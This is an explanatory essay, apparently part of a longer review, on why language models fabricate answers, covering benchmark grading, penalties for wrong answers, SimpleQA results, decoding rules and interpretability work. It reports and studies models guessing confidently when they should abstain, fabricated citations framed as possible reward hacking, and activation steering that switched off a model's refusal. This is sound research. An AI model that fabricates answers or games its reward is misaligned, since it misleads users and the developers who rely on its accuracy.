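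Pretraining discourages both kinds of model. Developers adjust the weights to minimise the loss, the average of −log p over the training text. Suppose the model's probability for every statement above the cut-off were multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities were then rescaled to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a slight change in s would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. They expect δ to be small after pretraining because a large model can easily make such a simple adjustment.

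Post-training can move a model away from that minimum, as it did with GPT-4, whose calibration got worse. The theorem therefore does not imply that chatbots must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never fabricates by combining a calculator with a database of answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim to prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that fabrication is inevitable. Their proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model can decline to answer. In the first proof, they number all possible models and all possible questions, and define the true answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number gives. Every model is then wrong at least once, but an abstention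 also counts as wrong because it is not the true answer. Their second argument concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running, which no algorithm can answer in every case. Here they allow the model only two outputs, yes and no. Mohsin and colleagues themselves describe refusing to answer as incompleteness, and say that attempting an answer leads to hallucination.

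### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a guess never scores less than "I don't know", and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right.

Deducting L points for a wrong answer changes the calculation. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

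q − (1 − q) × L

An abstention scores zero, so answering is better only if

q > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. It is 0 with no penalty, 0.5 with a penalty of 1, 0.75 with a penalty of 3 and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces a chosen threshold, t/(1 − t). (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which is a slip.)

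OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how much the choice of penalty can matter. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, each with a single undisputed answer. According to the paper, an ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible and leave unanswered those it is not confident about. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025. The last three columns of the table show the models' scores under the formula, in points per 100 questions.

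| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a deduction of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a model that always abstained would beat them.

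The error rates on SimpleQA are not typical of ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most questions were included only if they made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate.

SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, programming and other skills, gave no credit for them. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score less than a fabrication. Some other tests do give credit, such as a well-known test of social bias that includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

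Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks penalise wrong answers and that each prompt state the penalty and the matching confidence threshold. This makes the rubric open, whereas a closed rubric does not disclose how errors are graded. Under a closed rubric, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that rarely does may depend on the undisclosed penalty. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best under every penalty by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, which they call behavioural calibration. Several Indian entrance exams also penalise wrong answers and tell candidates so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

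### The SimpleQA experiment

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the grading rule determines if a method for reducing fabrication looks like an improvement. The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes the set-up. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. (Horokh and Rizzo list GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2.) The penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9. The prompt explained the scoring under the open rubric and contained only the question under the closed rubric.

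The method tested was a consistency check in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

In the earlier example, the right answer had a probability of 0.60 and the three wrong ones had probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Two independent samples are both right with a probability of 0.36 and give the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.065. The check therefore reduces errors from 40 to 6.5 per cent, but it also reduces accuracy from 60 to 36 per cent. The average score falls from 0.60 to 0.36 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but rises from 0.20 to about 0.30 if the penalty is 1.

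Horokh and Rizzo report the same pattern in the four real models. The check made them abstain more and hallucinate less, but lowered their accuracy. It reduced their net score under the closed rubric and raised it under the open one. Stating the rubric made all four models abstain more often, even without the check.

Part of this result is arithmetic, since any method that lowers accuracy must lower the score when errors carry no penalty, and whether it raises the score otherwise depends on the penalty. Only an experiment could show that the models responded to the stated rubric and that the check still improved their scores. A developer would reject the check if they compared the two versions by accuracy, but adopt it if they used a stated penalty. The experiment did not train any models, so it could not show that past grading had caused these models to guess.

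### From benchmarks to training

The claim that benchmarks sustain fabrication depends on public tests influencing training. Kalai and colleagues mostly argue for this link rather than measure it. They say that developers optimise models to do well on the main leaderboards, and note that Google and OpenAI report results on many of the benchmarks examined in the paper. But in their summary for OpenAI, they concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A developer may choose the version of a model with the highest accuracy, or use a similar right-or-wrong rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. Either would favour guessing, but the size of the effect depends on training decisions that developers keep private.

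The OpenAI models in the table are evidence that leaderboards don't fully determine whether a model guesses. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half the questions, while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was two points lower than the other model's. However, the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which change in training produced the abstentions.

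Training can also encourage guessing without rewarding it. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new facts first reduced hallucinations and then increased them. One possible reason for the increase is that training a model on answers it had not already learned teaches it to answer whether or not it has the information. If so, the effect comes from the training examples, and changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove it.

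#### Rewarding abstention

The formula for test scores also applies to rewards in reinforcement learning. If a model's guesses at a question are right with probability q, training with a penalty L for wrong answers should make the model guess less often when q is below L/(1 + L) and more often when q is above it. Without a penalty, training never favours abstaining over guessing.

A right-or-wrong reward hardly encourages guessing, though, when the model has no information about a fact. A randomly guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Many training methods sample several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If a model makes eight random guesses at a birthday, the chance that any of them is right is about 2 per cent. In the other 98 per cent of cases, all eight score zero and the model learns nothing. The reward must therefore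 encourage guessing mainly through questions that the model gets right some of the time, say 30 per cent, and the habit may then extend to others. This fits better with the claim that grading allows fabrication to persist than with the claim that grading creates it.

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer changes the average reward for guessing a birthday at random to about −0.99, which strongly favors abstaining. But the method can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes writes it. A developer may first have to add examples of abstention, just as Ranzato and colleagues had to start from a model that could already write passable text.

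If the penalty for wrong answers is fixed, a model may learn to score zero on difficult questions by never answering them, even where it would usually be right. Varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt would reward the model for adjusting its caution to the penalty. Developers could check whether it does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across penalties.

Researchers could measure how grading affects fabrication by training two copies of one model on the same questions, one with no penalty for wrong answers and one with a penalty of 3. They would then compare the copies' errors and abstentions on new questions, using prompts that don't mention scoring. If the incentive explanation is right, the copy trained without a penalty should fabricate more. If both fabricated equally often, the reward would matter less than Kalai and colleagues suppose.

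### Guessing when told not to

If a model guesses only because guessing is rewarded, it should stop when the prompt discourages guessing. Models do so only partly. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday although the prompt asked for a date only if it knew. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check raised scores under the open rubric. Withholding answers can raise a score only if those answers were right less often than the threshold requires, so the models had still been giving answers that they should have withheld under the rules in the prompt.

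One reply is that a sentence in a prompt cannot undo a habit a model acquired over long training. This is plausible, but it makes the incentive explanation hard to refute with prompts alone, because it can account for either result. If models abstain when told about a penalty, they are responding to incentives, and if they don't, their earlier incentives were too strong for the prompt to override.

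Another possibility is that the model cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Until it can, no scoring rule will make it abstain on the right questions. Kalai and colleagues think this ability is easier to acquire than knowledge. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence. The success of the consistency check also suggests that much of the information needed for this is available, at least to software that can compare two answers.

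*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. The paper compares questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest response looks different. Using tests specified in advance, the researchers measure how fabricated citations change with post-training and with the prompt. If fabrication depended only on missing knowledge, it should change little when only the prompt or the reward differs. The researchers also examine the model's internal state and whether a plausible surface feature can stand in for a real citation.

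### Errors that are not guesses

Some false statements do not come from a choice between guessing and abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues include several other causes in their own theory. A model may repeat a misconception common in its training text. It may also be too simple for the task, like the trigram models of the 1980s, which chose each word based only on the previous two. Given either "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the letters in DEEPSEEK is a modern example. Other problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any practical computer.

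A well-calibrated model could abstain in many of these cases, so better grading might still help. Long answers are harder to grade this way. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains a single falsehood, but it is usually more useful for an uncertain model to omit a doubtful detail than to refuse to write the biography. A grader would have to score each statement separately and decide how much to penalize omissions.

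Penalties are least effective when a model is confident and wrong. Simhi and colleagues found such errors even on facts that the models had stated correctly under another prompt, and Pawar and colleagues found many questions on which ten samples gave the same wrong answer. The consistency check misses these errors because the two answers agree. If a model estimates that a false answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, it should still give that answer under a penalty of 9. Only a penalty above 19 would make it abstain, and it would then also withhold every true answer to which it gave a 95 per cent chance or less.

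## Where the two kinds of explanation compete and where they fit together

A penalty for wrong answers changes how readily a model answers, and a decoding rule changes which of its possible answers it writes. Neither gives the model a fact it never learned. These sound like rival explanations of fabrication partly because a single false birthday raises several questions at once:

- Why did the model give false dates so much probability?
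- Why did it write one of them?
- Why did it give a date at all, instead of saying "I don't know"?
- Why did its developers not remove the fault before release?

Researchers often discuss only some of these explanations. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review three explanations of hallucination, none of which is decoding: the statistics of training and scoring, the limits of what any computer can work out, and training on human ratings. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite a survey that lists random decoding, snowballing and exposure bias as causes, along with overconfidence and rare training examples. They neither test nor dispute these causes, but note that similar sources of error have a long history in machine learning and offer a more general theory.

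### Which explanation answers which question

Kalai and colleagues' work on pretraining explains why false dates are probable when the right one is missing from the training text. This half of their theory does not depend on grading, although people tend to discuss it with the incentive explanation. Exposure bias and snowballing also help explain why falsehoods become probable, but only later in a text. Once GPT-4 had written that 9677 is not prime, a false factorisation was a likely continuation. The explanations are compatible here, because missing facts can account for a first falsehood and the model's own words for some later ones.

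We need the decoding rule to explain why the model wrote one answer rather than another. The rule matters most when the truth or an abstention is among the probable candidates, and much less when the model has only 365 equally uninformed guesses.

The two kinds of explanation compete over why the model answered instead of abstaining. According to the incentive explanation, training left "I don't know" with too little probability. Alternatively, "I don't know" may have had plenty of probability but decoding chose a different first token, or the opening words may have committed the model to giving a date. In each case, the user sees the same confident false date.

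Only the incentive explanation does much to explain why fabrication survives development, since this depends on what developers measure and reward. But the same measurements affect which decoding methods they adopt.

### One birthday under several decoding rules

This example uses invented numbers to show how training and decoding interact. Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.30 and spreads the remaining 0.70 evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets about 0.0019. Every answer with a date begins with "Her birthday is", followed by a single token for the date.

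Sampling at temperature 1 produces a date 70 per cent of the time, and nearly all of these dates are wrong. Choosing the most probable whole answer would instead produce "I don't know" every time, because that answer is more than 150 times as probable as any one date.

Greedy decoding does the opposite because it compares first tokens. "Her" has a probability of 0.70, since it begins all 365 dated answers, while "I" has 0.30. After "Her birthday is", the model has to name a date, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Hundreds of bad guesses win here because they share a first token, whereas the right answer in the cathedral example lost probability because it had several possible first tokens.

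Lowering the temperature moves sampling towards the greedy result. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of the two possible first tokens become 0.49 and 0.09 before rescaling, so the model gives a date 84 per cent of the time.

Now suppose further training raises the probability of "I don't know" to 0.60 and leaves 0.40 for the dates. Greedy decoding then starts with "I" and abstains, but sampling at temperature 1 still gives a wrong date about 40 per cent of the time.

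| Decoding rule | Errors if "I don't know" has 0.30 | Errors if "I don't know" has 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 31% |
| Greedy | 99.7% | 0% |
| Most probable whole answer | 0% | 0% |

With greedy decoding and an abstention probability of 0.30, a developer could remove every error by changing either the decoding rule or the training, so both explanations are correct about this model. Asking what share of the errors training causes in general also makes little sense, because the answer depends on the decoding rule. The same change in training removes 30 percentage points of error under sampling, almost 100 under greedy decoding and none under the whole-answer rule.

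The result for greedy decoding also depends on wording. If the model had to reply with a bare date, as in the question about Adam Tauman Kalai, the answers that give a date would share no opening phrase. Even if the model wrote the date one digit at a time, the most probable first digit, "1", would have a probability of only about 0.23. Greedy decoding would then choose "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates do not show how likely it was to abstain, since even with an abstention probability of 0.30, sampling would produce three dates in a row about a third of the time.

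The whole-answer rule works here because the model spreads its probability over many dates. If the model gave a wrong date a probability of 0.35 and "I don't know" 0.30, the rule would select the wrong date. It would also select "I don't know" at 0.30 over the right date at 0.28. On a yes-or-no question, a model that knows nothing about the answer could give 0.35 to each option and 0.30 to abstaining, and the rule would produce a guess.

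### The error bound under other decoding rules

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors applies to any probability distribution over responses, so we can apply it to what a model writes under a particular decoding rule as well as to the probabilities that training produced. The important change between the two is in δ, the measure of miscalibration.

The argument that δ should be small after pretraining applies to the distribution the developers trained, which sampling at temperature 1 reproduces. It gives no reason to expect a small δ when a user lowers the temperature or decodes greedily.

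For example, suppose that in the training text, 30 per cent of such cases have the response "I don't know" and the other 70 per cent have the right date. Each question then has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. The table shows the actual error rate, averaged over many people whose birthdays the model doesn't know, and the lowest rate the bound allows.

| Output | Actual error rate | δ | Lowest rate the bound allows |
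|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 69.8% | 0 | 69.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.3% | 0.14 | 55.0% |
| Greedy | 99.7% | almost 1 | 0% |
| Most probable whole answer | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Temperature 1, abstention trained up to 0.60 | 39.9% | 0.30 | 39.5% |

At temperature 1 the bound is nearly exact. At temperature 0.5 the bound is weaker, although the model makes more errors. The bound rules out no error rate for greedy decoding or the whole-answer rule, yet greedy decoding is almost always wrong and the whole-answer rule is never wrong. So a larger δ makes it possible for a model to stop fabricating but doesn't ensure that it will.

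The last row shows that post-training affects the bound through the same term as decoding. Both can move the model's output away from the frequencies in the training text, in a helpful or a harmful direction. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues accept this for post-training, writing that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model can still estimate its chances of being right very accurately, but it outputs "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

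Researchers could measure the effect in real models. According to the preprint, an auditor can estimate δ by comparing how often training texts exceed the bound's probability cut-off with how often the model's own outputs do. Repeating this for each decoding rule would show how much of the bound remains in ordinary use.

### What Kalai and colleagues set aside

The preprint claims that its analysis "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction". This is mathematically correct because we can write any distribution over whole texts as a product of next-token probabilities, so producing text one token at a time need not add errors. The *Nature* version describes the theory as covering errors that arise "when generating with calibrated next-word predictors". The theorem has not changed, and the paper defines next-word prediction as the same multiplication of probabilities, so the restriction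 to calibrated predictors is more important than the restriction to next-word predictors.

Kalai and colleagues also write that they are "ignoring computation" and that a model's architecture can introduce additional errors, which are large exceptions. GPT-4, for example, made far fewer errors on Zhang and colleagues' yes-or-no questions when it reasoned before answering. An ideal distribution would favour the right answer whether it came before or after the reasoning, but a transformer may be unable to compute that distribution in the steps available for one token. The theory therefore shows that fabrication can occur without any problem specific to writing token by token, but it doesn't show how many additional errors such problems cause.

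Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version that the simple statistical account does not fully explain fabricated references to books and articles. Publications are usually listed in many places, such as personal web pages, CVs and the reference lists of later papers. Few should therefore appear only once in the training text, so the bound based on facts that appear only once predicts few errors. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their bound is a minimum, so extra errors do not contradict it, but those errors must be explained by storage, recall or generation. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts a model has stored but cannot state directly, so generation plausibly plays some part.

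### What decoding cannot supply

A decoding rule can only choose among a model's existing probabilities, so it cannot reveal a birthday about which the model has no information. In the illustration, no rule produces the right date more often than once in 365 attempts. This weakens the strongest claim for generation-time explanations, that a good enough decoding rule could eliminate fabrication. A rule that always abstained would do so, but it would be useless.

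Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), who use language models at Trane Technologies to diagnose faults in heating and cooling equipment, reach the same view in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. They do not count lower temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations. They argue, without testing it, that it makes answers more repeatable but cannot correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the weights. Their most successful method put structured data about the equipment into the prompt. GPT-5 judged the resulting answers better than its ordinary ones in all 100 trials, but it was grading its own answers, and Freeman and colleagues don't claim that its verdicts establish factual correctness.

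Generation-time methods can do more to make a model withhold bad guesses. One such method is Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, which withholds an answer unless a second attempt agrees with it. In the birthday illustration, two samples at temperature 1 would give the same date only about once in 750 attempts. The check would therefore cut errors from 70 per cent to about 0.1 per cent while withholding almost no right answers.

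The check reduced accuracy more on SimpleQA because the models knew many of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. The two kinds of explanation fit together closely here because a change in generation reduced fabrication, and the grading rule determines whether a developer would want to keep that change.

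### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

Studies of models' internal activity suggest how training and generation might combine in a real system. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declined to speculate by default and answered a question only when something inhibited that default.

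Internal activity associated with familiar names and known answers inhibits the model's refusal to answer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, this can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. The familiarity can then switch off the refusal, and the model produces an answer it has no basis for.

The researchers also triggered the failure deliberately. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up. When they injected signals of familiarity into its activations, Claude stopped refusing and began to hallucinate.

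Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar signals earlier. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many components that people can try to interpret. Some components indicated whether the model recognised an athlete, a film or another subject. Strengthening these components could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused.

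Ferrando and colleagues identified these components in a base model, before any training as an assistant, but the same components also controlled refusals in the chat version. They infer that post-training reused a mechanism the base model already had. If so, pretraining produced the recognition, and post-training connected it to the decision to answer or refuse. This fits the incentive explanation, since training with different rewards could make the model require stronger evidence before it answers.

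The decision to answer or abstain takes place during generation. Researchers reversed it without changing the weights, so the same trained model could abstain. But they had to alter its internal activity, which no ordinary decoding rule does. By the time a decoding rule is applied to the next-token distribution, a familiar name may already have reduced the probability of "I don't know" to almost nothing.

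The mechanism suggests a prediction that does not follow from the bound based on facts seen only once. If familiarity switches off refusal, then among people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, the model should invent more birthdays for those whose names appear there more often. Adam Tauman Kalai may be such a case, because his name appears on many papers. This is a guess, since the findings on the default refusal come from Claude and the false birthdays from DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could test the prediction by asking for missing facts about people who differ only in how often their names appear.

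A smaller experiment shows how internal signals and decoding can combine. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes giving a small Google model the name Michael Batkin while strengthening components linked to the basketball player Michael Jordan. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the most probable next token. Greedy decoding would always write "basketball", while sampling at temperature 1 would write it one time in eight. However, these components were specific to Jordan, so strengthening them may have supplied the wrong sport as well as a signal that the name was familiar.

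#### Why refusal is hard to teach for some errors

A model's familiarity with a subject may also limit what better incentives can achieve. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on a model's knowledge of the subject from those with little connection to it. In the first kind, the model's internal activity varies by subject and can resemble the recall of a true fact. The second kind has a more distinctive pattern.

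The researchers trained models to refuse, using 1,000 hallucinated answers replaced by refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. After training on hallucinations unconnected to knowledge of the subject, a LLaMA model refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but only 28 per cent of those where it drew on such knowledge. Training directly on the knowledge-based errors raised the second figure only to 33 per cent. The researchers conclude that these errors have too little in common for the model to learn a general pattern of refusal.

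This result weakens the idea that fabrication persists only because developers do not reward abstention, since the model still answered most of the harder questions after training that encouraged refusal. However, that training used a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers might work better, because the model would also learn from its own mistakes.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives a general description that fits these findings. On its account, a model will inevitably generate some poorly supported continuations, and the failure occurs when the surrounding system accepts one as an answer. If part of the problem is that the model misjudges what it knows, telling it to refuse when unsure will be unreliable, and a separate check could catch some of the errors it misses. The description doesn't settle whether better training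 or an external check is the best remedy, but it explains why both can help with the same error.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Because training and generation interact, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. The table shows what to expect if either explanation accounts for most of the answers a model should have withheld.

| Change | What stays fixed | If generation is the main cause | If training incentives are the main cause |
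|---|---|---|---|
| Different decoding rule | Weights | Abstentions replace many guesses | New guesses replace old ones |
| Different penalty for errors in training | Decoding rule | Guessing changes little | A higher penalty reduces guessing |
| Neutral opening words | Weights and decoding rule | The model abstains more often | The model still guesses |

#### New decoding, same weights

In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, searching for more probable answers than greedy decoding finds did little to improve average accuracy. These results count against token selection as a major cause of wrong answers. But accuracy does not show whether another decoding rule would have produced more abstentions, and the birthday illustration suggests that the largest effect would be on abstentions. Yeom and colleagues leave to future work the question of how commitment failures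 behave under temperature and nucleus sampling.

A suitable test would sample many answers to each question, group them by meaning, and compare the total share that abstain with the greedy answer. If greedy decoding often named a date when abstention was the largest group, the shared-opening problem would be real. If abstention hardly ever appeared among the samples, the decoding rule could not be responsible.

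Changing the prompt also leaves the weights fixed, but it changes the probabilities that the decoding rule uses. For the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to make its best guess.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

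The same trained model declined most of the questions, but answered nearly all of them when a sentence in the prompt told it to guess. If we assume that its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of those it gave without being told to guess. So the model had useful information about when it was likely to be wrong, but the instruction was enough to make it answer anyway.

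Prompts worked less well at discouraging guesses. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. It seems easier to get a cautious model to guess through prompting than to stop a model from guessing, although the two results come from different models.

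#### New rewards, same decoding

The refusal-tuning experiment is close to this test because it changes how a model learns to respond to questions it gets wrong, but it trains the model on examples instead of rewards. A full test would vary only the penalty for wrong answers during reinforcement learning.

The decoding rule can affect the results even in this test. In the birthday illustration, raising the probability of abstention from 0.30 to 0.45 would change nothing under greedy decoding, because the dated answers would still have a combined probability of 0.55. Raising it to 0.51 would eliminate every error. Researchers who measured only greedy answers could conclude that a reward had no effect or that it solved the problem, when the change was gradual. They should also measure the total probability of abstaining.

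#### A different first token

Sok and colleagues have already given models the first token of the right answer, but that token was also a clue. A neutral opening, such as "About her birthday:", would not hint at the answer. If the usual opening words commit the model to giving a date, the neutral opening should make it abstain more often on facts it lacks, without making it withhold many facts it knows.

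Yeom and colleagues' measurements suggest that some errors originate before the model starts writing its answer. They trained a classifier to predict whether an answer would be wrong from the model's internal state before it wrote the first token. The classifier scored between 0.61 and 0.87 for instruction-tuned models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for base Llama models. An error that is predictable at this point cannot be due entirely to a later random draw. But the classifier may only have been detecting difficult questions, and a predictable error might still disappear if the model began its answer differently.

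#### Changing both at once

The most informative experiment would combine these changes by training two copies of a model with different penalties, then testing each copy with greedy decoding, sampling and a rule that groups whole answers, using both ordinary and neutral openings. If the penalty reduced guessing by a similar amount in every condition, training would be the main influence on whether the model abstains. If it reduced guessing under some decoding rules but not others, as in the birthday illustration, neither explanation would be enough on its own. Researchers would also have to report results separately for facts the model can state under other prompts, because abstaining on those facts hides a right answer instead of preventing a fabrication.
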